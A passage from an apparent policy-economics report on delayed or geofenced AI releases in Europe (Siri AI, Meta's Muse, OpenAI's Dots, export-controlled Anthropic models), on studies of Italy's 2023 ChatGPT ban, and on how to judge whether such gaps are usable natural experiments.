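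The British wait had several possible causes. The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners* (2026) reports that the UK's data protection and competition regulators talked to Meta before the launch. Meta committed to a voluntary scheme of monitoring and reporting, and the competition regulator says its involvement made the app's terms and conditions fairer. Meta also signed agreements with British retailers such as Marks & Spencer and Sainsbury's, as it had with Mexican companies, and such deals take time to negotiate in each country. Technical problems are another possible cause. The week before the launch, Reuters reported that Meta's staff had raised concerns about Muse's performance, including about a message that contained random bank balances. Most of the problems apparently came from a bug that Meta has since fixed.

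Meta did not mention the EU in its British announcement, so the reason Muse is still unavailable there has to be inferred. One possible cause is a DMA rule that forbids a gatekeeper such as Meta to combine personal data from Instagram or Facebook with data from its other services unless the user has been given a specific choice. The rule may well apply, because Muse can turn travel videos a user has saved on Instagram into a holiday itinerary. Data protection law and the AI Act are other possible causes. Meta may also simply not have launched in the EU yet, since most of the world outside the EU is waiting too.

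### Models withheld for American reasons

Europeans also went without some models in 2026 for reasons unrelated to European law. Under a trusted-access programme, a developer gives a powerful model only to organisations it has selected. The GovAI researchers name Claude Mythos, GPT-5.5 Cyber and GPT Rosalind as examples. These models do not count towards the 11 percent, because the zero for early 2026 covers only models released to the public.

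A trusted-access programme limits a model to chosen organisations, so it separates countries only indirectly. Banks in Milan and Ohio that are outside the programme both lack access. An evaluator would find a gap in access between Europe and America only if the developer had chosen more American organisations, and would need the list of participants to check.

In June the American government created a gap itself, with an export control directive that, according to CSIS, barred non-citizens from Mythos and Fable. Losing Fable affected ordinary users more, because it had been widely available, while Mythos was already limited to trusted partners. The GovAI dataset ends before the directive, but the researchers write in their summary that Anthropic pulled both models as a result.

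The two descriptions differ on who lost access. If the restriction followed citizenship, a French engineer in San Francisco lost Fable and an American student in Paris should have kept it, so comparing people in France with people in the United States would mix those who had access with those who didn't. If Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone because it could not check citizenship reliably, Americans lost access too, and there was no gap between Europe and the United States to study. An evaluator would have to establish from Anthropic's records which of these happened, and on which days, before using the episode.

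The GovAI researchers suggest that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation. Evaluators therefore can no longer treat the United States as a neutral baseline for release dates. When a model is available in the US but not in the EU, the cause may be EU policy, US policy or the developer's own decision.

### The dispute over who is responsible

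The companies themselves decided on the European delays described above, except for Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, which a regulator imposed. The Commission emphasizes this point. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier insisted that the decision on Siri AI was "Apple's and Apple's only". Apple replies, in effect, that the law left it no acceptable alternative.

Part of this disagreement is about words. The Commission is right that the DMA permits Siri AI, but it can also be true that Siri AI would be on European iPhones if the DMA did not exist. Similarly, if a city requires every restaurant to have a second fire exit and an owner chooses to close because building one would cost too much, the law still permits the restaurant, but the restaurant would be open without the law. To measure what a law caused, an evaluator needs to know what would have happened without it. Whether the law permits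 the product matters more for deciding whom to blame.

The more serious charge is that companies that could afford to comply exaggerate the difficulty and withhold products, publicly blaming the law so that customers will complain and put pressure on regulators. In that case, the law is still part of the cause, but the delay reflects the company's bargaining strategy rather than the cost of complying. It could end when regulators give in or when the company gives up.

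Some facts fit this suspicion. Apple published a statement blaming EU regulators on the day it introduced the product, months before the software was due to reach anyone. In an earlier article, Markeviciute wrote that the Siri AI delay had turned the DMA from a debate within the "Brussels bubble" into a consumer issue, which a company applying pressure would want. Regnier said that Apple had been unable to develop a solution that met EU privacy and security standards and had then asked for an exemption.

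Other facts count against it. Withholding a flagship feature in the EU is expensive, since Europe brings in nearly 27 percent of Apple's sales, although that figure includes countries outside the EU. Apple also released Siri AI on devices that the DMA's duties do not cover, including the Mac, where a company that wanted only to annoy European voters could have withheld it too. The Mac release is not decisive, though, because most people would notice the absence on the iPhone.

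The trend is more informative for language models, whose EU delays dwindled to nothing by early 2026 while the GDPR remained in force. If Meta and the others had been holding models back mainly to get data protection law repealed, they should have continued until it changed. The trend therefore fits GovAI's explanation, that companies were waiting for clarity and then got it, better than it fits a campaign for repeal. But companies may also have given up such a campaign because they were losing European customers to rivals.

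A company's internal estimate of the engineering work, made before the public argument began, would settle the question. Regulators can sometimes demand such documents, but researchers usually cannot. Until someone publishes one, an evaluator should separately record the stated cause, the evidence for it and who made the decision. The table does this for the main cases.

| Release | Who went without | Cause, and how well established | Length | What stayed available | Who decided |
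|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, web app (2024) | EU | Uncertain; regulation is the usual cause in GovAI's dataset | 71 days | The API | Anthropic |
| Llama, multimodal version (2024) | EU, but not the UK | Privacy law, according to Meta | No EU release planned when Meta announced the decision | Text-only Llama models | Meta |
| Meta AI assistant (2024) | EU | Probably data protection law | About five months after the UK launch | Other companies' chatbots | Meta |
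| Sora (2024) | EU and UK | Regulation, according to press reports | Almost twelve weeks | ChatGPT | OpenAI |
| Siri AI (2026) | EU users of iPhone, iPad and Apple Watch | The DMA, according to Apple; the Commission disputes this | Still missing in November 2026 | Siri AI on Mac and Vision Pro | Apple |
| Dots (2026) | European Economic Area, UK and Switzerland | No reason reported | Up to three months; apparently none for Plus subscribers | ChatGPT | OpenAI |
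| Muse (2026) | EU; the UK at first | No reason reported | 77 days in the UK; no EU launch announced by late November | Meta's other apps | Meta |
| Claude Mythos, GPT-5.5 Cyber, GPT Rosalind (2026) | Organisations outside the programmes, in any country | Security concerns | Open-ended | The same developers' public models | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Claude Fable and Mythos, withdrawal (2026) | People who were not American citizens, or possibly everyone | US export controls; well established | From 12 June 2026 | Anthropic's other models | US government |

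## What the Italian ban on ChatGPT showed

Most of the models in the previous table reached Europe late or not at all, and no one measured what Europeans lost. The exception is an earlier case, when Italy went without ChatGPT for four weeks in the spring of 2023. Several teams of economists compared Italians with people in other countries who still had it.

### Four weeks without ChatGPT

In March 2023 a security flaw let some ChatGPT users see other people's chat histories and personal details. On 30 March Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante found no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train the models, and could fine OpenAI up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide sales. A chatbot cannot answer without processing what people type, so OpenAI complied by blocking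 Italian internet addresses on 31 March. It restored the service on 28 April, after adding an age check to keep out children under 13 and letting users object to the use of their data for training.

Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, stress that the order was unexpected and motivated by privacy. Because Italians had no time to prepare, the weeks before the block are a clean baseline. The motive matters because neighbouring countries would have been a poor comparison if the Garante had acted in response to unusually good or bad performance by Italian programmers or companies.

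### One study, two versions

The first results appeared within three weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used time-stamped activity records from GitHub, a platform where programmers store and share code. They compared about 1,800 users in Italy with about 6,400 in Austria and France. Their preferred outcome measure was releases, which are packaged versions of a program that other people can install.

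Among users who named an employer or other organisation in their profile, the chance of publishing a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points relative to the neighbours during the first two working days of the ban. The usual chance was 2.4 percent, so the paper's headline finding was that output fell by around half. The difference then disappeared. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought people had probably lost the time looking for ways round the block.

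The headline finding, a fall in releases, was fragile. Its margin of error includes both a fall of a tenth and a fall of nine tenths. Releases are rare, and the broader measures of activity showed no significant change. Among users who named no organisation, no measure changed significantly.

In June 2024 Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced this paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). They followed 36,358 users and added Spain to the comparison group. They compared the four working days from 27 to 30 March with the four from 3 to 6 April, leaving out the weekend and Good Friday. Instead of counting only releases, they recorded whether a user produced any output on a given day, which could be a code change, a closed issue (a logged bug or request), a completed pull request (a proposal to change a project's code) or a release. They dropped the split by organisation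 and divided users by experience, separating accounts opened before 2017 from newer ones.

| Group | Outcome on a given day | Usual rate | Change during the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | Any output | 23.1% | +0.6 points, not significant |
| Less experienced | Any output | 23.4% | +1.9 points, weakly significant |
| Less experienced | A proposed change accepted | 2.7% | +1.2 points, significant |
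| Experienced | Any output | 22.9% | −0.8 points, not significant |
| Experienced | An issue closed | 2.0% | −0.8 points, weakly significant |

The ban no longer appeared to halve output. It had no clear effect overall, and it apparently made the less experienced half more productive. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT in early 2023 often gave wrong answers about code and that beginners could not tell. They cite an experiment by Kabir and colleagues in which 52 percent of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were incorrect and people overlooked the errors 39 percent of the time.

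The two versions do not strictly contradict each other, since the broad measures did not change significantly in the first one either. But the second includes releases only within a wider measure of output, so readers cannot tell whether the original finding holds in the larger sample. Both versions have the same authors, study the same ban and cover mostly the same days, yet a different choice of outcome and subgroup turned a large loss into a small gain for beginners. Both nevertheless end with a warning to policymakers about the economic cost of bans.

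The evidence that beginners gained also has problems. When researchers test many outcomes, a few will look significant by chance. After Kreitmeir and Raschky correct for this, the rise in any output is no longer significant, though the rise in accepted changes still is. They also run a placebo test, which dates the ban a week early and should therefore find no effect. They describe its results as small and insignificant, but this isn't true of accepted changes. As a share of the proposals closed, accepted changes fell significantly among Italian users as a whole in the last week of March, and by 0.6 points among the less experienced. That week is also the "before" period in the real comparison, so up to half of the 1.2-point rise during the ban could be a return to normal after a poor week.

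A further test covered only projects with contributors from both Italy and the comparison countries. Among users on the same projects, the output of experienced Italians fell. This comparison is fairer in one way, because everyone is working on equally difficult code. But it also makes interference more likely. If a programmer in Turin takes longer to review the work of a colleague in Lyon, the colleague has to wait, and the ban has affected the comparison group.

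### A longer comparison

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, argue that four days are too few to judge software development, which goes through cycles of design, writing, testing and feedback. They followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the ban, the four weeks of the ban and four weeks after it. To make the groups more alike, they matched Italians with French and Portuguese users who had similar profiles, activity and programming languages before the ban. They then compared weekly counts of three kinds of activity.

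| Outcome | What it counts | During the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | New projects, code changes, pull requests | −6.4% | −0.7%, not significant |
| Knowledge sharing | Reviews of others' code, issue reports, discussions | −2.8%, not significant | +9.6% |
| Skill acquisition | Programming languages the user had never used before | −8.4%, weakly significant | +1.3%, not significant |

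All the changes are relative to the weeks before the ban and to the comparison group. Productivity fell when access disappeared and recovered when access returned, as one would expect if ChatGPT was useful. The paper's summary concludes from all three results that access to ChatGPT raises productivity by 6.4 percent, knowledge sharing by 9.6 percent and skill acquisition by 8.4 percent.

Access to ChatGPT alone cannot explain the middle figure, the increase in knowledge sharing. If access raised sharing, sharing should have fallen during the ban, but it did not fall significantly. Italians also shared more in May than in March, although they had ChatGPT in both months. Bonabi and colleagues suggest that the tool's return freed time which developers then spent helping each other, but developers presumably had the same free time before the ban.

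A French holiday may explain part of the rise in sharing. In the week-by-week estimates, the rise is significant in only one of the four weeks after the ban, 13 to 19 May, when it reaches 21 percent. That week contained Ascension Day, a Thursday holiday in France but not in Italy or Portugal. The study adjusts for the number of official working days, but this would not capture the Friday, which many French people also take off. If French developers were less active that week, Italians would look more active by comparison.

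The same problem could affect the productivity result. Only the first and last of the ban's four weeks show a significant fall. The last week included 25 April, a Tuesday holiday in Italy and Portugal but not in France, and many Italians also take the Monday off. The 8 percent fall in the first week fits the loss of ChatGPT better.

But Kreitmeir and Raschky studied that same first week and found no overall fall in output. The two studies disagree more sharply about beginners. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that losing ChatGPT helped them, but in *Beyond Code*, users in the bottom quarter by time on the platform lost 15.2 percent of their productivity during the ban and had not fully recovered four weeks after it. More experienced users showed no significant change in productivity, though the middle group took up 15.2 percent fewer new languages.

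Some of the disagreement may come from definitions. The 2024 paper counts half of all users as less experienced, while *Beyond Code* counts only the newest quarter as novices. The main outcomes also differ. If a developer goes from ten changes a day to five, a measure of volume falls by half, but a measure of whether they produced anything that day stays the same. However, Kreitmeir and Raschky also tried measures of volume, and the less experienced users' output still rose. Nobody has reconciled the two findings, so an evaluator should not cite either as the effect of the ban on beginners.

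### Investors and analysts

Bertomeu and colleagues looked at the stock market instead. They scored industries by how many of their workers' tasks ChatGPT could perform or speed up, then compared Italian companies with companies elsewhere in Europe of similar size and profitability in the same industry. More exposed Italian companies lost about 9 percent of their value during the ban relative to less exposed ones, and small and young companies lost more. The Italian market as a whole did not change significantly, so the 9 percent is a gap between companies rather than a loss to the country.

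A 9 percent fall in share price is far too large to be explained by four weeks of lost work. If a company is worth 15 times its annual profit and the ban wiped out its profit for an entire month, the loss would be one twelfth of a year's profit, or about 0.6 percent of the company's value. Investors must have been reacting to something else, probably the prospect of more Italian action against AI. The share prices of exposed companies showed no notable recovery in the two months after ChatGPT returned, and Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that the ban may have damaged confidence in their long-run prospects. Share prices therefore combine the effect of going without a model with the effect of expecting stricter regulation, and an evaluator who wants to measure only the first cannot easily remove the second.

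Their study of financial analysts comes closer to measuring lost access. An Italian company may have one analyst in Milan and another in London, and the ban affected only the one in Milan. The researchers located analysts by the country codes of their office telephone numbers and found that those in Italy issued fewer forecasts during the ban than analysts abroad who covered the same company. This comparison rules out the explanation that there was less to forecast about Italian companies that month.

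They also found that bid-ask spreads on Italian shares widened. The spread is the gap between the prices at which someone can buy and sell a share, and it tends to widen when some traders know much more than others. Spreads widened less for companies with many foreign shareholders, who still had access to ChatGPT. This fits the idea that small Italian investors had been using ChatGPT to understand company news, although nobody observed this directly.

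### How many Italians kept using it

A block on Italian internet addresses is easy to get round. A virtual private network (VPN) sends a user's traffic through a computer in another country, so a request from Bologna could appear to come from Zurich. Tor, a free network that hides where traffic comes from, can do the same. Bolici, Varone and Diana (2024), in *Banning Disruptive Technologies is Likely Unpopular and Ineffective*, studied public reactions to the ban and found users working together on ways to bypass it.

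Kreitmeir and Raschky tried to measure this leakage. They used data from other EU countries to estimate how much Italians would have searched for VPNs without the ban. On Monday 3 April, the first working day of the ban, Google's index of these searches was 52 points higher than the estimate. The gap shrank over the next three days and averaged about 21 points over the working week. Use of Tor through bridges, which are unlisted entry points to the network, rose by about 9 percent, while use through the ordinary entry points barely changed.

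Neither figure measures how many people kept using ChatGPT. A search is only a sign of interest, and the economists had no daily data on VPN use. The Tor result is also hard to interpret. A bridge hides the fact that someone is entering Tor, but OpenAI sees only where the traffic comes out, so a bridge should be no better than an ordinary entry point at getting around OpenAI's block. A bridge could help an employee get past a company firewall, which may be why the growth was in bridges.

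Leakage matters because the studies compare all Italian users with all users elsewhere, whether or not they lost anything. If those who kept access carried on as before, and those who never used ChatGPT were unaffected, then

measured effect = a × (1 − v) × e

where a is the share of developers who used ChatGPT before the ban, v is the share of those who found a way round it, and e is the effect on a person who really lost it. Take the 6.4 percent fall in productivity and suppose that 40 percent of Italian developers had been using ChatGPT. If none of them got round the block, the fall among those who lost access was 6.4 / 0.4 = 16 percent. If a quarter did, it was about 21 percent, and if half did, it was 32 percent. Nobody has measured a or v for these developers, so nobody can say which figure is right.

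Both teams therefore argue that leakage can only make their estimates too small, which is true if getting round the block takes no time or effort. But the first version of the GitHub study attributed the fall in releases to the time people spent getting round it. If so, part of the measured loss comes from installing VPNs, and a short study could overstate how much losing access affects someone's work.

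Bonabi and colleagues check for leakage by using only the first week of the ban, when they assume few people had a VPN yet. Their estimates barely change, and they conclude VPNs did not matter much. But searches for VPNs peaked on the first working day. By the end of that week, many people who wanted to get round the block had probably done so, so the first week had leakage too.

Leakage also varied between groups. Bertomeu and colleagues note that many companies, especially listed ones, bar staff from installing VPNs on their networks, while many open-source programmers work for themselves. This difference could explain why the first GitHub study found an effect only among users with an organisation. It would also mean that estimates for office workers and independent programmers cover different mixtures of people with and without access.

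Some developers could have switched to another tool, which would dilute the estimates in the same way. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that two rival chatbots, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude, remained accessible during the ban. *Beyond Code* says neither had launched in Europe, and the finance paper confirms this for Bard, which arrived in July 2023. Everyone agrees that GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that completes lines of code, still worked in Italy. Productivity fell by 5.2 percent in projects written in languages that Copilot fully supported and by 8.5 percent in the others. The difference could be due to chance, but it is in the direction that switching to Copilot would produce.

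### How much weight the design can bear

The Italian ban offers about the best comparison between places available on this subject. A regulator imposed it without warning, for reasons unrelated to the outcomes being compared, and it applied only in Italy. French, Spanish and Portuguese developers kept access to ChatGPT and worked under the same EU data protection law as Italian developers. With the later delayed releases, by contrast, the company usually chose when and where to hold a product back.

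The ban's main statistical weakness as a natural experiment is that only one country lost access. The studies observe tens of thousands of users and calculate their margins of error as if each user were a separate piece of evidence. But anything else that happened in Italy that month, such as a long weekend, affected many of those users at once. Adding more Italian users would narrow the margin of error without removing the effect of such events, so the placebo tests and the choice of comparison countries matter more here than sample size.

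The ban was also short, and many people expected it to end. By 6 April the press was reporting that OpenAI would offer the Garante remedies. Programmers who expect a tool back within weeks can postpone the work that needs it, but those who have lost it for good have to learn another way to do that work or switch to a competing tool. The estimates therefore provide little evidence about the effects of a model never becoming available.

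The sizes of the effects also don't carry over to current products. ChatGPT was four months old when Italy lost access to it, and it answered questions in a browser window. If its wrong answers slowed beginners down, losing a more reliable model would hurt them more. Losing an agent that writes and tests code by itself would also be a different kind of loss from losing a chatbot.

These studies estimate some of the order's drawbacks for work and markets, but none measures safety or tests whether the order achieved the Garante's aims of protecting personal data and keeping children off the service.

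Comparing Italy with its neighbours worked for measuring lost access, but it would have missed much of the gain in privacy. When OpenAI reopened the service in Italy, it announced more transparency and more rights for users across Europe. A French user who objected to the use of their data in May 2023 was therefore benefiting from an Italian order.

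## Testing whether a delayed or geofenced release is a usable natural experiment

A natural experiment is an event that gives some people a product and keeps it from others for reasons unrelated to the outcome under study. The Italian ban came close, because a regulator imposed it without warning. Most of the other gaps began with a company's decision. Before using one, an evaluator should find out who chose the timing, whether people really went without the product, whether the outcome stays inside the territory, and whether enough events occurred to count. They also have to be clear about which effect the comparison measures, because it is rarely the one people debating the AI Act have in mind.

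### Who chose what to hold back

Companies do not pick products for delay at random. In June 2026 OpenAI released Record & Replay, which turns one recording of a user doing a task on a Mac into a skill that the software can repeat. The launch excluded the EU, the UK and Switzerland, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* release notes. In September the company withheld its agent, Dots, from European Pro subscribers. But in October paying users around the world began to receive a new ChatGPT model and interface on the same day, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*.

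The two products that Europeans had to wait for can act in users' accounts or watch them work. RTTNews reports that Dots connects to more than 10,000 plug-ins and services, including Gmail and Google Drive. If companies tend to launch their riskiest products last in Europe, after American users have found the worst faults, Europe will record fewer incidents per product even if European rules made no product safer.

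An evaluator can use American data alone to check whether companies kept their riskier products out of Europe. They would compare incidents in the first months after US release for products held back from Europe and products launched everywhere. If the held-back products caused more incidents, companies were selecting on risk, and a simple comparison of Europe with America would overstate the benefit of European rules.

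Companies can also choose launch countries based on how useful the product would be there. Meta launched Muse in Mexico and the UK with local retailers as partners. An evaluator who compared online spending in the UK and Spain would partly measure whatever else those retailers did that autumn to win customers.

Siri AI is a better natural experiment in this respect. Apple decided to withhold it, but the choice of devices followed the DMA, whose gatekeeper duties apply to the iPhone and not to the Mac. The Commission had designated Apple's iPhone software before Siri AI existed, so the assistant's usefulness on either device did not affect which one the duties covered.

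### Whether people really went without it

Many people looked for ways around Italy's ban on ChatGPT in 2023, and a VPN was enough. How easily people can get around a block depends on the product. The block on Siri AI is probably harder to get around, because an iPhone can check more than an internet address, such as the country of the owner's account. Meta distributes its Llama models as files, so a colleague in London could send the multimodal version to an office in Paris. OpenAI's notes exclude Europeans on the Pro plan from Dots but don't mention those on Business Premium, so a Pro subscriber in Berlin may only have needed to buy another plan. The evaluator should therefore measure use directly, for instance by asking people in places with and without the release which tools they used last week.

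People who can't get one product can usually use another. During the 71 days when the Claude 3 Opus web app was unavailable in the EU, Europeans could reach the same model through apps built on its API, or use another company's chatbot. Suppose Opus saves a translator 60 minutes a week compared with having no chatbot, and a rival saves her 50. If she uses the rival during the delay, she loses 10 minutes a week. A study that measures this loss is correct about the delay, but it can't be used to estimate how much time she would lose without any frontier model.

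French iPhone owners can also install rival chatbots, and BuzzArena's *iOS 27.3 : la nouvelle version de Siri AI est là* reports that Siri AI works in French on compatible Macs. Apple's dispute with the Commission is over Siri AI's access to messages and other apps, which rival chatbots on the iPhone lack. A study of French iPhone owners would mostly measure the value of that access.

### Whether the outcome stays inside the territory

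Delaying a model's release in the EU can change how long a person in Lyon takes to rearrange a dentist's appointment. It does little to protect a hospital there from cyberattacks, because the attackers may live where the model is available. An evaluator who found no difference in attacks between the EU and places with the model could not conclude that the model was harmless.

Sometimes the evaluator can choose an outcome that depends more directly on local access to the model. When OpenAI kept its video generator Sora out of Europe, Europeans could still see clips that Americans had made with it, so counting the clips Europeans saw would have revealed little. Counting the clips that European accounts uploaded would have worked better, though a European could also post an American friend's clip.

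### Counting serious incidents over 71 days

Some harms stay inside a territory, such as a medical chatbot giving a resident dangerous advice. But serious incidents are rare, and delays are short.

If the EU had 12 serious incidents a year (an invented rate), an evaluator would expect 12 × 71/365 = 2.33 of them over the 71-day delay. If incidents happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of seeing none when m are expected is e^(−m), where e is about 2.718. Even the strongest possible result, no incidents during the delay, would therefore have a probability of e^(−2.33), or about 10 percent, if the delay changed nothing. Researchers usually want that probability to be below 5 percent.

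| Incidents a year | Expected in 71 days | Chance of seeing none if the delay changed nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.17 | 31% |
| 12 | 2.33 | 10% |
| 15 | 2.92 | 5.4% |
| 16 | 3.11 | 4.5% |
| 24 | 4.67 | 0.9% |

The chance of recording no incidents by luck falls to 5 percent at about 15.4 incidents a year. At 12 a year, even a count of zero would not meet the usual standard. The Italian ban lasted only 28 days, and at the same rate a period that short would pass without incidents by luck 40 percent of the time.

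These figures are optimistic because they assume that a delay could prevent every incident. If the delay prevented half, the evaluator would need about 20 expected incidents in the window, or a little over 100 a year, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. The absence of one web app is unlikely to prevent half of a continent's incidents. If Claude 3 Opus would have been involved in 5 percent of them, its absence would have prevented about 0.12 incidents.

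Incidents also come in clusters, for example when one fault in a product harms several people in the same week. If the 12 incidents a year came in four clusters of three, there would be a 46 percent chance that none occurred during a 71-day window.

Pooling the delays does not make the design usable. At a rate of 12 incidents a year, about 93 would be expected during forty delays of 71 days each. If each missing product accounted for 5 percent of incidents, the delays would have prevented fewer than 5, while a count of 93 varies by chance by about 10 in either direction. In practice, many of the delays also overlapped, leaving fewer separate days to observe.

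### One territory, however many users

Small counts are not a problem for outcomes such as the time people spend on a task, because the evaluator can observe thousands of people. But all the Europeans lost access together, as all the Italians did in 2023. *Extensions for Inference in Difference-in-Differences with Few Treated Clusters* (Alvarez and Ferman, 2023) shows that when only a few places receive a treatment, the estimate is right on average but does not converge on the true effect as the evaluator adds untreated places. It still includes the effects of whatever else happened in the treated places. Ordinary significance tests don't account for this. Alvarez and Ferman cite examples in which we might expect such tests to find an effect more than 60 percent of the time when there is none, instead of the intended 5 percent.

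Counting the 27 member states separately helps only as far as their luck differs, and an EU-wide event would affect all of them.

In 2011 the economists Timothy Conley and Christopher Taber proposed a better method, which uses the untreated places to estimate how much outcomes vary by chance. Suppose an evaluator has data from 20 countries where Siri AI is on sale. Each country's change in task time is within 4 minutes of the average for the 20, but the EU's change is 6 minutes above that average. By chance alone, the EU would have the largest change of the 21 places about once in 21 times, or 4.8 percent.

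The calculation assumes that chance variation is about as large in the EU as in the other countries. Averages for small countries vary more because they come from fewer people, so the evaluator has to adjust for size. Alvarez and Ferman explain how to do this when places receive the treatment at different times. The method also needs many unaffected places, which an evaluator studying lost access has but one studying developers' safety work does not.

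### What an absence says about the law

If a manufacturer does not sell a car in France, nobody crashes that car there. French drivers may be safer as a result, but the car's absence does not show whether safety rules improved the cars on French roads.

Comparing Europeans who lack a withheld model with Americans who have it measures the effect of availability. It does not show whether a law made the models that Europeans can use any safer. Testing that would require comparing released versions with each other, or developers with other developers.

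A model's absence from Europe may still do good. If a signatory of the Code of Practice held the model back because of its risks, the law helped prevent the harm it would have done there. An evaluator could count this as a benefit of the absence, but it is a different benefit from a safer model.

A delayed European release also makes it hard to compare the model's first month in Europe with its first month in America. By the time the model reaches Europe, the developer has had weeks to fix the faults that the first users found, so Europeans may be getting a better product because they waited, whatever the reason for the wait.

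The reason matters when the evaluator turns from the absence to the AI Act. What the Act costs people through late releases is roughly

loss = weeks of delay the Act causes × loss per week of delay

A delay caused by data protection or competition law can help estimate only the second term. If a study of Dots found that subscribers lost an hour a week by going without an agent, and the Act later delayed a similar agent in Europe by three weeks, a reasonable first guess would be a loss of three hours each. But for releases up to May 2026, *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* found no strong evidence that the Act had delayed anything. Multiplying the hour by all the weeks that Europeans have waited for AI products would attribute to the Act the effects of the GDPR, the DMA and companies' own plans.

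### Siri AI on iPhones and on Macs

If the block does not affect some people inside the EU, the evaluator can improve on a simple comparison of the EU with elsewhere by using a triple difference. This means calculating a difference-in-differences in each place and subtracting one from the other.

For Siri AI, the unaffected group within the EU is Mac users. The evaluator also needs a comparison country outside the EU that shares a language with the EU country being studied, because language affects access too, and Siri AI does not support German. French-speaking Switzerland would suit a study of France, since the restriction covers only the 27 member states that Apple lists and Swiss iPhones have Siri AI. China would be a bad choice, since The Straits Times' *Apple delays Siri AI for iPhone users in the EU* reports that Apple is withholding the assistant there too while it works through local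 rules.

The table gives invented figures for the minutes people take to do a fixed set of errands, such as finding an address in their messages and booking a nearby restaurant. "Before" is the summer of 2026, and "after" is the autumn, when Siri AI was available on Macs in both countries and on recent iPhones in Switzerland. It was not available on any iPhone in France or on older iPhones in Switzerland.

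| Device | Country | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent iPhone | France | 30 | 27 | −3 |
| Recent iPhone | Switzerland | 30 | 21 | −9 |
| Mac | France | 32 | 25 | −7 |
| Mac | Switzerland | 31 | 25 | −6 |
| Older iPhone | France | 34 | 34 | 0 |
| Older iPhone | Switzerland | 33 | 32 | −1 |

The evaluator starts with recent iPhones and Macs, leaving the older iPhones aside:

1. In France, subtract the Mac users' change from the iPhone users' change: −3 − (−7) = 4.
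2. Do the same in Switzerland: −9 − (−6) = −3.
3. Subtract the Swiss result from the French one: 4 − (−3) = 7.

The evaluator would report that the block added 7 minutes to French iPhone users' errands. Subtracting the change among French Mac users removes anything that affected everyone in France, such as a bank's new login page, which in this example added a minute to everyone's errands. Subtracting the Swiss result removes the ordinary difference between phones and Macs. The design assumes that, if Apple had withheld nothing, the gap between iPhone and Mac users would have changed by the same amount in both countries, so the two groups don't need to be on parallel trends.

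But the true time lost in this example is 5 minutes. Many Mac owners in France also carry an iPhone. Because Siri AI was missing from the phone, they used it more on the Mac, got better at it and finished 2 minutes sooner. The block therefore changed the times of people it was not supposed to affect.

#### Where the triple difference breaks

*Three's a crowd* (De Nicolò, Biondi and Mazzocchi, 2026) shows that if a policy spills over onto the comparison group in the same territory, a triple difference has the same flaw as a difference-in-differences and measures the effect on the treated group minus the spillover. Here that is 5 − (−2) = 7. If French people had instead lost the habit of using Siri AI on their Macs and become 2 minutes slower, the estimate would have been too small, at 5 − 2 = 3.

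Many economists have used triple differences since 2020, often to deal with spillovers. De Nicolò and colleagues found that some studies assume there are no spillovers and others argue about the direction of the bias. A third approach is to compare the spared group with its counterpart abroad and treat the difference as the spillover. For the invented Mac users, this gives −7 − (−6) = −1, when the true spillover is −2, because the comparison includes the extra minute from the French bank. The approach works only if Mac users in the two countries would have moved in parallel, the kind of assumption the triple difference was meant to avoid.

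Their solution adds a third group in each country that the policy affects neither directly nor indirectly. For Siri AI, owners of older iPhones who don't also own a Mac are a good candidate. *Siri AI fehlt in der EU auch mit iOS 27.2* explains that the assistant needs an iPhone 15 Pro or newer, so the owner of an ordinary iPhone 15 cannot use it on the phone in Paris or in Geneva. Comparing recent iPhones with older ones gives −3 − 0 = −3 in France and −9 − (−1) = −8 in Switzerland. The difference is 5 minutes, the true effect of the delay. Comparing Macs with older iPhones gives (−7 − 0) − (−6 + 1) = −2, the true spillover.

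De Nicolò and colleagues tested the method on a special economic zone around the ports of Campania, in southern Italy, which from 2018 offered tax credits to firms in export industries. They compared these firms with firms in other industries and with firms in a similar part of Sicily that had no zone. Employment rose by about 6.8 percent in the targeted firms and by 3.8 percent in other firms that the zone could have helped indirectly. If every firm in the comparison group had received that indirect benefit, the ordinary triple-difference estimate would have been only 3.0 percent.

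The repair fails if the policy also reaches the other country. The block also applies to app developers in the EU, so Siri AI might do less with French apps for people in Switzerland. The evaluator would then be subtracting a Swiss change that the block had altered. De Nicolò and colleagues show that when spillovers reach both places, the ordinary triple difference is right only if the spillovers happen to cancel. For Siri AI, the problem should grow with time because developers cannot submit apps that use the new interfaces until the spring, according to *Siri AI für alle Entwickler geöffnet*. A study that ends before then is safer.

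The evaluator should also assign people to groups by the devices they owned before Apple's announcement on 8 June 2026. Otherwise a French enthusiast who buys a Mac to get Siri AI would move from the affected group to the spared one. If Apple lifts the block, which BuzzArena reports could happen in 2027 at the earliest, the gap between the groups should close. If it stayed open, that would suggest the evaluator had been measuring something else.

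### Dots for Pro and Business Premium subscribers

OpenAI split the release of Dots in a similar way. According to its notes of 29 September 2026, Dots went to Pro and Business Premium subscribers in supported markets, but Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland had to wait. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Global Reach of AI Agents Dots to ChatGPT Subscribers* gives the date of the European expansion as 2 December, 64 days later.

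Suppose an evaluator records the weekly hours that subscribers spend on email and scheduling. In Europe, the hours fall by 0.2 for Pro subscribers and by 1.0 for Business Premium subscribers, so Pro subscribers save 0.8 hours less. In Canada, the hours fall by 1.3 and 1.1, so Pro subscribers save 0.2 hours more. Subtracting the Canadian gap from the European gap gives 0.8 − (−0.2) = 1.0, an estimated loss of one hour a week in time savings for European Pro subscribers.

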